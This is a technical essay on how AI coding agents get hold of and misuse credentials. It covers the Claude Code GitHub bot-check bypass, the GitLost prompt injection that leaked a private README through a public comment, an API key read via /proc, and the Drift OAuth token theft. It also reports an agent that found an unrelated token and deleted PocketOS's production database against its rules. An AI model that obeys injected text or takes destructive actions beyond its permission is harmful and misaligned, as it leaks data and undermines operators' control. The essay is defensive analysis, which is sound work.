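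Branch protection comes too late to prevent this, because the tests usually run before anyone reviews the change. GitHub withholds secrets from jobs that start from a fork (an outsider's copy of a public repository), but a coding agent with write access normally pushes to a branch of the repository itself, so this safeguard doesn't apply.

Each job in GitHub Actions gets a built-in token, and commits pushed with it don't start further workflows, while commits pushed with an App's token do. Anthropic therefore advises users whose tests don't run on Claude's commits to switch from the built-in token to an App's. This is reasonable, since untested code from an agent is also a problem, but the switch allows code to run before a person has seen it. Haulos' solution is to put the build jobs in a sandbox with the same network limits as the agent.

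### Public repositories stay within reach

Haulos develops Airut, a system that lets people send tasks to Claude Code by email and Slack. He gave its agents a GitHub App installation token limited to two repositories. Their network requests also went through a proxy, a program that checked each request before passing it on and blocked addresses belonging to other repositories. Haulos then had Claude test the system for weaknesses every night. After several rounds, Claude managed to create an issue in a third repository.

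The request passed the proxy because it went through GraphQL, an interface in which all requests go to one address and the repository appears only in the body. Haulos found that GitHub accepted a token for two other repositories because the third repository was public, and GitHub lets any authenticated account, including an App, open issues in public repositories. Claude had blamed the App's organisation-wide installation.

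*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports the same behaviour and adds that the App needs no explicit permission for it. If so, restricting a token to read-only access probably wouldn't prevent it, though neither source describes testing that case.

A token limited to a single private repository keeps the agent out of the organisation's other private code, but the agent can still post that repository's contents in a public issue, where strangers can read them. All three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta can therefore still be present.

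Haulos closed the gap in the proxy, which now inspects GraphQL requests and rejects those aimed at repositories outside the token's list. It can also block particular operations, such as creating issues, in every repository. He concedes that this gap is probably not the biggest in most deployments, because an agent with open internet access has easier ways to send data out.

### The check that trusted every App

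Strangers can use the same freedom against an agent. Claude Code's integration uses an installation token by default. The token's access depends only on the App, so the integration itself has to check whether the person starting a run is entitled to that much access. It was meant to admit only users with write access to the repository. In January 2026, RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, found that the check exempted Apps by accepting any account whose name ended in `[bot]` without looking up its permissions.

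Administrators choose which Apps to install, but anyone can register an App, install it on a repository of their own and use its token to open an issue in somebody else's public repository. If the project had set Claude to run on new issues, that issue started a run. A second check rejected non-human accounts when Claude was answering mentions of its name, but runs with a preset prompt lacked that check.

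RyotaK analysed a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues in one of Anthropic's repositories. The agent read text written by strangers and was allowed to edit issues. A prompt injection could make it copy credentials from the build job into a public issue. An attacker could then use those credentials to obtain the Claude App's installation token for that repository, which had write access to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

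The token covered a single repository, but the damage could still have spread further. A similar workflow ran in the repository that holds the integration's own code. Other projects run that code in their build systems, so a malicious commit there could have reached all of them.

Anthropic fixed the bypass on 16 January, four days after RyotaK reported it, by extending the human-account check to runs with a preset prompt. According to RyotaK, version 1.0.94 contains this fix and fixes for several related problems. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale and paid $3,800, plus a $1,000 bonus for further bypasses. GMO Flatt Security sells security testing, so it has an interest in such findings, but the published code change supports RyotaK's account of the flaw.

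The integration now rejects every bot unless the workflow's author has listed it in the `allowed_bots` setting. Anthropic's *Security* page for the integration warns that bots on this list still skip the permission check. If the author enters `*` to allow all bots, any App can start a run again, including one that a stranger has just registered. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* describes a different gap in version 1.0.185, where the permission check and the filter for later comments relied on different events.

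The January flaw would have done less damage to a project that had registered its own App with only the Contents, Issues and Pull requests permissions. An attacker with that App's token couldn't have changed the workflow files, although write access to Contents would still have let them change the code.

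## GitHub Agentic Workflows and the GitLost leak

In the attack RyotaK described, the agent could read credentials because it ran in the build job that held them. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's product for running agents in GitHub Actions, is designed to prevent this. A maintainer describes a task in a Markdown file, and an agent such as Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini carries it out. By default, the agent has read-only access and no credentials of its own. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub ended the preview on 28 October 2026 and opened the product to every repository on github.com.

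In July 2026, during the preview, Noma Security published GitLost, a demonstration in which one of these agents posted a private file in a public comment. The agent used permissions to read and comment that the workflow's authors had given it, without breaking out of its container or stealing a token.

### An agent that can read but not write

GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, sets out the design. It assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will abuse its legitimate channels. GitHub Actions makes this dangerous because everything in a job normally runs with the same level of trust. Tokens sit in environment variables and configuration files, where an agent that can run shell commands can find them.

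GitHub therefore divides the work among containers, which are isolated environments on one virtual machine. The agent's container reaches the internet only through a firewall that limits it to a list of domains. A second container, the API proxy, holds the key for the language model and forwards the agent's requests to it. A third runs the MCP gateway, which starts the MCP servers and is the only component with access to their tokens. The agent's calls to those servers pass through the gateway, and GitHub's MCP server runs behind it in read-only mode.

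This hides the credentials but doesn't stop the agent from using them. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the API proxy doesn't authenticate callers inside the agent's container, so any code running there may be able to use the model through the proxy. Similarly, the agent never sees the GitHub token, but through the gateway it can read anything that the token and the gateway's rules allow.

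The agent can't change anything on GitHub directly. It sends each proposed change to another MCP server, called safe outputs, which holds the proposals until the agent has stopped. GitHub's software then checks them in three ways:

- **Type:** the workflow's author lists the kinds of change allowed, such as comments or pull requests.
- **Number:** the author can set a maximum, for instance three pull requests per run.
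- **Content:** the software removes recognisable secrets and unwanted links.

A separate job, with write access for that kind of change, carries out whatever passes. These checks are ordinary code, so they apply the same rules whatever an injected instruction has led the model to attempt. They can also assess all the proposed changes together, which a check on each call can't do. But the agent can't react to the results of its changes during a run. For example, it would need another run to fix a pull request that failed its tests.

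Workflow authors can bypass this arrangement. The product's default strict mode rejects workflows that give the agent write permissions, but an author can change the defaults or add custom jobs, which don't go through all the safe-output checks. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) also notes that the protection in the October release depends on how each workflow is configured.

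### One triage run through the stages

The agent that labels new issues could run as an agentic workflow. These are the lines that limit its access, followed by its instructions:

```
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    toolsets: [issues, labels]
    allowed-repos: current
    min-integrity: none
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    max: 2
---

Read the new issue and choose up to two existing labels for it.
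```

GitHub's compiler turns the settings between the dashed lines into a second file, the lock file, which GitHub Actions runs. An author who changes a permission has to recompile the workflow, so a reviewer can see the change in the lock file. The instructions below the dashed lines load at run time, so edits to them take effect on the next run.

When somebody opens an issue, the run goes through these stages:

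1. The pre-activation stage checks the role and permissions of whoever triggered the run. A workflow that labels everyone's issues has to let strangers pass this check.
2. The activation stage sanitises the issue's title and text and passes them on to the agent. It stops @mentions from notifying people, makes HTML tags harmless, removes links to untrusted domains and cuts off very long text.
3. The agent starts with read-only access. If it wants the list of labels, it calls GitHub's MCP server through the gateway, which applies the two limits under `tools`.
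4. The agent proposes a label. The safe outputs server stores the proposal, and the agent stops.
5. A threat-detection job starts a second AI agent, which normally uses the same engine with different instructions. It examines the proposal, any code changes and the original prompt for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. It can't write to GitHub, but it can stop the run.
6. GitHub's software checks the proposal against the safe-output settings, and a job with write access to issues adds the label.

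This removes a weakness of the installation token described earlier, whose write access to Issues also allowed commenting on issues and closing them. The job in stage 6 has the same broad permission, but it runs GitHub's code for adding labels, and the agent can't make it do anything else. An injected instruction to comment on the issue would fail because the file doesn't list commenting as an output.

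### Trust levels from merged to blocked

The `min-integrity` line belongs to integrity filtering, which decides what the agent sees based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. GitHub Next, the company's research group, defines five levels:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests, and commits on the default branch |
| `approved` | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
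| `unapproved` | Content from contributors, including first-time contributors |
| `none` | Content from anonymous users and first-time users with no history |
| `blocked` | Content from users the maintainers have explicitly blocked |

A workflow sets a minimum, and the gateway removes anything below it from the results of the agent's tool calls. An agent that restructures code can work with `merged` content alone, so it never reads an unreviewed contribution. Because the filter doesn't try to recognise malicious text, an attacker can't get past it by rewording an instruction.

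Maintainers can raise or lower the level of individual items by naming trusted users and bots, endorsing an issue with a chosen label or emoji, or marking it down with another emoji. Disapproval overrides endorsement, and nothing overrides a block. If a workflow uses labels for endorsement, its author should not let a triage agent apply those labels. Otherwise a stranger might get the agent to endorse the stranger's own issue.

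Integrity filtering replaced the lockdown mode that GitHub had built for its MCP server. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March announced that agentic workflows would no longer turn on lockdown automatically. Instead, the minimum integrity level would be `approved` for workflows in public repositories and `none` for those in private ones. Workflows that authenticated with a GitHub App were at first exempt from the minimum on public repositories, but GitHub ended that exemption on 21 March, according to its *Weekly Update* (2026) of 23 March.

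Like lockdown mode, the automatic minimum hides most outsiders' bug reports. For triage, GitHub Next suggests `unapproved`, which lets regular contributors through but not unknown accounts. In its FAQ, as of September 2026, GitHub tells workflow authors to set `none` if a workflow needs to see everyone's issues. The filter is therefore weakest in the workflows that read the most text from strangers, and these have to rely on the other limits.

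### Which repositories the agent can read

One of those other limits is the repository allowlist, called `repos` in GitHub Next's article and `allowed-repos` in the later documentation. It can allow particular repositories, all repositories under one owner, all public repositories, or only the one where the workflow runs. The gateway enforces it for GitHub's tools.

The May 2026 documentation gave `all` as the default for `allowed-repos`, meaning every repository the token can reach. By default, a workflow can read only its own repository and public ones, so `all` adds no other private repositories. To let the workflow read another private repository, its author has to supply an additional credential, such as a personal access token or a GitHub App. If that credential covers the whole organisation and the author leaves out `allowed-repos`, the agent can read every repository in the organisation.

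The extra token may not appear in the workflow file either, because the product automatically uses a secret with the reserved name `GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN`, according to GitHub's documentation. This is convenient for people who run many workflows, but a colleague who reviews the file sees a short list of read permissions for one repository, while the agent may be able to read many other repositories.

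Integrity filtering can't make up for a token that grants too much access. GitHub Next wrote that it "cannot prevent leaks across repos", because it grades how trustworthy data is and doesn't enforce who may see it. The system already recorded when data came from a private repository but didn't yet stop that data from going somewhere public, a control GitHub Next planned to add later.

### The public comment that carried a private file

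In *GitLost*, published on 6 July 2026, Noma's research lead Sasi Levi describes an attack on this gap. Levi used two repositories belonging to the researchers, a public one called `poc` and a private one called `testlocal`. A workflow in `poc` started whenever somebody assigned an issue to a person. It read the issue and could post a comment in reply.

The researchers left the workflow public, and mcp.directory's *GitLost*, an article on a site about MCP servers, reprints its settings. These are the ones that matter for access:

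```
on:
  issues:
    types: [assigned]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
  pull-requests: read
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
```

The permissions are all read-only, and a comment is the only change the agent can propose. Nothing in the file gives access to `testlocal` or mentions another token. Developers who examined the demonstration concluded that the researchers had created a personal access token covering their private repositories and supplied it separately. If they stored it in the reserved secret, that would explain why the file doesn't mention it, but mcp.directory doesn't report how they supplied it.

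The issue looked like a follow-up from a sales executive after a meeting. It included routine points and questions about what the README file in each repository contained. After someone assigned the issue, the agent read both files and put their contents into its reply, which the safe-output job posted publicly. The private README contained only a title and a few words, but the agent could have quoted a more sensitive file in the same way.

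Each limit worked as configured and still let the file through. The token allowed the agent to read the file. The workflow set no repository limit of its own, and the integrity filter treats everything in a private repository as `approved`. The workflow's author had permitted comments, and the agent proposed one. The content checks look for things like access keys and suspicious links, and a README contains neither.

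The agent's token and the comment together completed Willison's lethal trifecta. GitHub had removed the agent's direct write access and limited its internet access, but a workflow that replies publicly to strangers needs some way to send text out. mcp.directory notes that the compiled settings for safe outputs accepted `*`, and infers that nothing checked whether an approved comment contained another repository's data. That fits GitHub Next's statement that the system recorded such flows without blocking them.

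### Why the model and the detector let it through

Levi writes that GitHub had guardrails against this kind of request, but that after trying several variations he got the model to answer by adding a single transition word. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the earlier refusals to Copilot, but the published settings list Claude Opus 4.6. Either way, Levi's description suggests that the refusals came from the model itself, and a refusal that one added word can undo doesn't limit what the agent can access.

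mcp.directory instead concludes that the added word got the request past the threat-detection job. Levi's account doesn't establish that, and the job was poorly placed to catch this leak in any case. It sees the proposed comment and the prompt but not the repositories themselves, so it may have no way of knowing that a quoted README is private. A rule that compared the source of the data with the audience for the comment wouldn't have to guess.

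### How the issue got past the automatic filter

The workflow ran in a public repository, where GitHub sets `min-integrity` to `approved` unless the author chooses another value. A stranger's issue falls below that level. The researchers' settings don't include `min-integrity`, so they hadn't switched the filter off there. The compiled file leaves the value to be filled in at run time, as GitHub's automatic setting requires.

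The most likely explanation is that the issue didn't have to pass through the filter, which is in the gateway and works on the results of tool calls. According to GitHub's description of the stages, the text of the triggering issue goes from the activation stage to the agent instead. Activation sanitises the text but doesn't filter it by author. A polite question in plain English has no tags or links to remove, so it arrives intact. If a workflow passes this text to the agent, setting the minimum to `approved` doesn't protect against it. The setting then protects only against other issues and comments that the agent looks up.

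The filter might also have let the issue through because of its author. According to mcp.directory, the researchers assigned the issue themselves, but it isn't clear from the article who opened it. If they opened it with the account that owns the repository, which the settings alone can't rule out, the issue counted as `approved` and would have passed by any route. In that case, the demonstration didn't test the filter against a stranger's issue, although the route through activation is still good reason to think one would have worked.

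The workflow in the demonstration starts when an issue is assigned to someone. Opening an issue on a public repository usually takes no special permission, but assigning it does, so an attacker would need a maintainer or some automation to assign it. Levi reports that an automation did so in the demonstration, contrary to mcp.directory's account, and that other triggers also worked in his tests. When assignment is the trigger, the check at the start of a run presumably applies to whoever assigns the issue, so a trusted colleague can start a run on a stranger's text without meaning to endorse it.

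### A flaw in the product or an over-permissioned workflow

Noma and SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* both call GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub Agentic Workflows. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi argues that the agent is "a credentialed actor" with access to repositories that the attacker can't open. On this view, GitHub built a confused deputy and relied partly on the model's judgement to control it.

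Several developers disagreed in comments on the researchers' issue. One pointed out that Noma had created the broad token by hand and given it to the agent, and asked how that could be GitHub's vulnerability. Another quoted GitHub's documentation, which tells authors to limit access to the minimum set of repositories. Expert Insights also describes the workflow as over-permissioned, but adds that the guardrail was too easy to bypass with the right wording.

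mcp.directory replies that a demonstration always has to create the conditions it demonstrates, and that the useful question is how many organisations have a similar setup. It guesses that more do than have checked, but neither it nor Noma offers a count. Levi's claim that an attacker only had to open an issue in an organisation using the product "and wait" is too broad without one. The organisation also needs a workflow with a token for other private repositories, a public output, and a trigger that the issue will set off.

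The token seems to me the wrong place to stop, but it's the right place to start.

Without the extra token, GitHub would not have returned the private file whatever the model did, so the workflow's permissions were the direct cause. But GitHub made the mistake easy, because the default allowlist covered everything the token could reach and an author could add the token without naming it in the workflow. The system also recorded that the data came from a private repository and that the comment was going to a public one, which was enough information to stop the leak. GitLost is better described as the result of a missing control, which GitHub had already acknowledged, than of a broken one.

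A Hacker News commenter quoted by mcp.directory suggests never giving such an agent permissions that the person using it doesn't have. GitHub already applies this rule to user access tokens. When the user is a stranger writing on a public issue, the equivalent is to set `allowed-repos` to `public`, or to `current` if the agent needs only the public repository it runs in. Either setting would have blocked the read from `testlocal` at the gateway. Removing the broad token is safer still, because it doesn't depend on the gateway.

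Noma's other recommendations are harder to apply. It advises organisations to keep user input separate from the agent's instructions. But a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) points out that a prompt is meant to be read as an instruction, unlike the data in a database query. An agent that answers questions in issues has to act, to some extent, on what strangers ask. Noma also advises limiting what agents can post in public, which GitHub's product supports through an approval step. After threat detection, the run pauses until a designated reviewer accepts the output, and the agent can't influence that pause. A reviewer who knew `testlocal` was private could have stopped the comment, but reviewing every reply removes much of the benefit of automating them.

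### What GitHub changed afterwards

Press reports from July describe GitHub's response differently. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub hadn't fixed the code or added Noma's proposed documentation note warning against sharing keys between repositories. mcp.directory also found no code fix, but says a documentation update had been under discussion as the remedy. Both accounts can be true if GitHub discussed the note but hadn't published it. GitHub didn't answer The Register's request for comment.

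The filtering changes in GitHub's weekly updates date from March, so they can't be a response to the July disclosure. Soon after the disclosure, though, GitHub's developers were working on the underlying gap. On 12 July they were reviewing code for a setting called `private-to-public-flows`, which lets an author permit data to move from private sources to public destinations. In strict mode the compiler would reject a blanket permission and accept only a list of named exceptions. The setting would be needed only if the gateway otherwise restricted these flows, so "no code fix" seems to have become outdated within a week. But GitHub Next had already planned such a control, so the timing alone doesn't prove that GitLost prompted it.

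GitHub's September FAQ doesn't present any of this as a fix for GitLost. Its answer on integrity filtering describes the same automatic minimum on public repositories and need to set `none` for triage. It still says workflow authors should supply a personal access token if a workflow has to read other repositories, so they decide how much that token covers. An explicit `allowed-repos` line is safer than a default that may differ between versions.

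## Credentials within reach that the task did not need

The agent in GitLost misused a token it had been given to read repositories. An agent can also use credentials that nobody meant to give it. If one of its tools can open a file or setting that contains a key, the agent has that key's authority, whatever its task is.

Agents can often reach such keys. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* reports that many frameworks guide developers to store API keys, the secrets programs use to access services, in unencrypted environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on securing agents in healthcare, describes an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, project settings and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

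### The API key in the build job

In June 2026 Microsoft reported this problem in Claude Code's GitHub integration, the same one that had trusted every App. Projects use the integration to review pull requests and sort issues, and it runs Claude inside a build job. Microsoft's researchers tested it in their own lab with a workflow that people without write access could start.

The job's environment variables included an Anthropic API key. Claude Code needs this key to send requests to the model, but the model can review code or sort issues without access to it. Depending on the workflow, the same job may also hold a GitHub token, cloud credentials and tokens for publishing packages.

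Anthropic had anticipated part of the problem. When outsiders could start a workflow, the integration automatically removed secrets from the environment of commands run through Bash, the agent's shell tool. It could also run those commands in a sandbox. But the Read tool, which opens files, ran inside Claude Code's main process, whose environment still contained the key. Linux exposes a process's environment variables as a file, so a tool meant for reading source code could also read the key.

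In the lab, the agent was led to read the key and reveal it by text that a stranger could have put in an issue. Neither the model's caution about keys nor GitHub's secret scanner prevented this. Depending on the workflow's settings, an attacker could have received the key through a comment, a web request or the job's log. A static API key works for anyone who has it, and Surapani and colleagues point out that the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one.

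Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. The Read tool now refuses to open certain files in `/proc`, the Linux directory that exposes information about running processes. This closes the route Microsoft found, but it relies on a list of forbidden files, so anything missing from the list stays open, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's objection to such lists. Microsoft notes that the key would not have been there to read if the Read tool had run in the same isolated environment as Bash.

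According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent could all leak keys or access tokens.

Microsoft recommends that a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers harm that doesn't involve sending data out. An agent that replies to strangers' issues must read untrusted input and communicate externally, so it must not have access to secrets. Microsoft also advises using a separate key for each workflow and watching for unusual use, which limits the damage from a leak.

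### How many workflows strangers can influence

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often projects expose their workflows to this kind of influence. They gathered 1,035 AI-related actions, which are packaged steps that people can add to a workflow, mostly from GitHub's marketplace. They then searched GitHub for workflows that used these actions, excluding forks, and collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. They tried to collect every workflow the search could find rather than a random sample.

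Their analysis program traced text that outsiders can write, such as an issue's title, to see whether it reached an agent's prompt or influenced a later script. It discarded workflows with an effective check on who could start them and flagged the remaining 519. The researchers reviewed all 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of the workflows they had collected.

That judgement came from reading the workflows, and the paper doesn't report attacking live projects. Maintainers have confirmed only a small part of the cases. The team prioritised 187 previously unknown cases for disclosure and had received 26 responses when the paper was written. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases. The total is probably a little low, because the researchers also checked 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised and found 13 real cases their program had missed.

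The danger varied greatly with the action a project had chosen. The shares below follow from the paper's counts.

| Action | Built-in control over who can start it | Workflows using it | Judged exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's `claude-code-action` | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's `codex-action` | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic's `claude-code-base-action` | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
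| Google's `run-gemini-cli` | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The two actions with built-in controls have the lowest shares, which is decent evidence for checking callers by default, although the actions differ in other ways too. `ai-inference` only sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, and the harm comes when a later script uses that answer without checking it. In 93 of the flagged workflows, the project had copied an old version of a GitHub template that could run the model's answer as a command in a step with a GitHub token in its environment. Only 103 of the 496 cases gave a stranger's text to an agent that had its own tools.

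Wang and colleagues counted workflows that strangers can influence, whether or not an agent in them can read a secret, so the 3.7% does not estimate how many would leak a key. Some of these workflows may hold nothing worth stealing, and a workflow that only trusted people can start may still hold keys that an agent could misuse by mistake.

### A token for web domains that deleted a database

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies, lost its production database (the one customers were using) this way, without any attacker. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

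In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that he was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

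Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume that held the production database, along with the backups stored on it. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup, and rental companies started Saturday without records of recent bookings.

Abdelwahab's post for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main facts: the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, and the token was scoped to the customer's whole account. The post doesn't name PocketOS, but it quotes the same command as Crane, and Tom's Hardware connects the two. Railway later recovered the data.

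Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the page for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right, because those tokens limit where an agent can act, but the post describes finer permissions only for outside apps that use OAuth. If Crane needed the token for production domains, one limited to the production environment could probably still have deleted the production database.

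Railway asked for no confirmation. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as one sent by text message. A delay doesn't interrupt every legitimate deletion as a confirmation would, but it only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time.

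PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against taking destructive actions unless asked. Crane published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion shows that the rules didn't stop the agent.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, lets the user choose the projects and offers a fixed set of tools. He claims that an agent therefore can't "go rogue", but this can only be true of calls made through the server. An agent that finds an account-wide token on the same machine can still call the API directly, as this one did.

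### Removing secrets and shortening their lives

The simplest remedy is to keep credentials off the machine where the agent runs. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose them. It lists common places to check, including `.env` files, saved Git passwords, cloud login files and private keys. It suggests giving the agent only the directories it needs, or copying just the source files.

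The drawback is that the agent can no longer do work that depends on those secrets. If its tests need a database password, somebody has to set up a test database with a harmless password or run the tests elsewhere. Keeping credentials out of a fresh container is fairly easy, but it is much harder on a developer's laptop because other programs expect to find them there.

When an agent does need a credential, a short-lived one limits the damage. If Crane's domain token had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But expiry does little to prevent misuse during the task, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

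An agent that uses short-lived tokens also needs a way to get new ones. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns against leaving a refresh token in the same environment, calling it a long-lived secret by another name. He recommends tying each token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a stronger version, in which hardware holds the key and the agent can't export it. A person signs a statement of what the agent may do with the key, and can be asked to approve individual actions.

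Another option is workload identity, in which the platform running a program confirms its identity and issues short-lived credentials, so nobody has to store a password. Surapani and colleagues note that this identifies the program but not the user it is working for, so a service still needs to get the user's identity from elsewhere. Many services also accept only static API keys, so the operator still has to store a long-lived secret.

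### A proxy that adds the credential

A credential proxy lets an agent use a key without holding it. The agent sends the proxy a request that contains no credential. The proxy, which runs outside the agent's environment, checks the destination, attaches the key, forwards the request and returns the response. *Caging the Agents* puts a proxy in a separate container beside each agent, so an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't copy the keys.

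Claude Code can send its model requests through a proxy that holds the Anthropic key. The workflow then wouldn't need to keep the key in the process that Microsoft's researchers got the agent to read. GitHub Agentic Workflows uses the same arrangement.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a product of this type made by their own company, Corvic. Code in the agent's sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, although the researchers couldn't find the credential in the sandbox's environment variables or in the file locations they searched. The product didn't attach the credential to requests to other sites. All 16 checks passed, but this was a small vendor test that didn't cover redirects or an attacker who controls an approved destination.

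A second connection in the test failed because the product put the key in a part of the request that the service didn't check. Nothing leaked, but the failure shows that somebody has to configure the proxy correctly for every service.

Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the service, so an ordinary proxy can't insert a key. Anthropic describes two solutions. The operator can install a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, but must then manage the certificates and catch programs that ignore the proxy settings. Or the operator can build a custom tool that makes the authenticated request outside the agent's environment. This avoids decrypting the traffic but takes separate work for each service.

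### Whether the proxy becomes the confused deputy

Thakker objects that a proxy which attaches credentials to any request is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". Hiding the key from the agent doesn't remove this danger. If PocketOS had kept its token behind a proxy that forwarded everything, the agent could have deleted the database without ever seeing the token.

Here the agent corresponds to Hardy's user and the proxy to his compiler. The proxy becomes a confused deputy if it lets the agent do whatever the proxy's own credential permits. It therefore needs a separate record of each agent's permissions and must check every request against that record before attaching the key.

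Thakker asks for an identity for each agent, least privilege and a list of allowed destinations. A destination list alone wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because adding a domain and deleting a volume use the same Railway address. Railway's API uses GraphQL, so a proxy would have to read the body of the request to distinguish the two actions, as Haulos' proxy had to for GitHub. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the type and contents of a request as well as its host.

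*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which a broker offers the agent a limited set of actions and carries them out itself instead of forwarding general requests. A domain tool built this way would have no delete-volume action to misuse. The design resembles the capabilities Hardy preferred, because each grant combines a particular action with the right to perform it. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it, so we don't yet know how well it resists attacks.

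Even a well-designed proxy will carry out a permitted action that was requested for the wrong reason, and Thakker points out that a simple request to an approved site can carry data in its address. On a scale that runs to 25, Kenney and colleagues judged that their product cut the risk of secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the risk of connections with too much access only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own estimates, but it is convincing that the second risk fell less, because hiding a token does not limit what it can be used to do.

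Still, none of this justifies giving the agent the key. A hijacked agent that goes through a proxy can do damage only while it can reach the proxy, and the operator can log its requests and cut it off, whereas a stolen key works from anywhere until someone revokes it. Because the proxy puts many keys in one place, it needs stronger protection than any single agent. Thakker also warns that storing the keys on the same machine as the agent only moves them.

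## OAuth connections to outside data: the Drift token theft and the MCP rules

A proxy can keep a credential away from an agent, but someone still has to decide what the credential covers. For data held by outside services, such as email, files and customer records, people usually decide this through OAuth, which lets a user give an application limited access without handing over a password. In August 2025 thieves took the OAuth tokens of an AI chat agent and used them to copy business records from hundreds of organisations.

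### One connection, from consent to token

Suppose a user wants an agent to read reports in an online file store. The connection involves the user, the application that runs the agent (the client), the file store, and an authorisation server, which signs users in and issues tokens. It takes five steps:

1. The client opens the user's browser at the authorisation server and requests a scope, here `files:read`.
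2. The user signs in and sees a consent screen, which should name the client and the access it wants.
3. If the user agrees, the authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It may also get a refresh token for renewing it.
5. The client attaches the access token to each request, and the file store checks that the token is valid and covers the operation.

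A technique called PKCE protects the code on its way back. The client creates a secret before step 1, sends only a value derived from it, and must send the secret itself in step 4. Someone who intercepts the code can't exchange it without the secret.

The access token usually has no such protection. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, a leaked token gives away everything its scope permits.

A scope also limits only the application. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that scopes don't define the user's own permissions. If an administrator and a junior employee both grant an agent `files:read`, the administrator's agent can probably read far more.

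### The Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their own customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. Google reports in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that a group it tracks as UNC6395 used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August 2025, and possibly for longer.

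The thieves first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases they could see. They then exported records, including users' names, email addresses and phone numbers. In one query, they requested up to 10,000 support cases. Google concluded that they mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People paste credentials into support tickets, so read access to one system can lead to a break-in at another.

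Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but that figure doesn't show how many lost data. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* describes the same campaign.

The thieves used valid tokens to access Salesforce without going through the agent, so a more cautious model or an approval prompt before each tool call would have made no difference. The theft involved neither prompt injection nor a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

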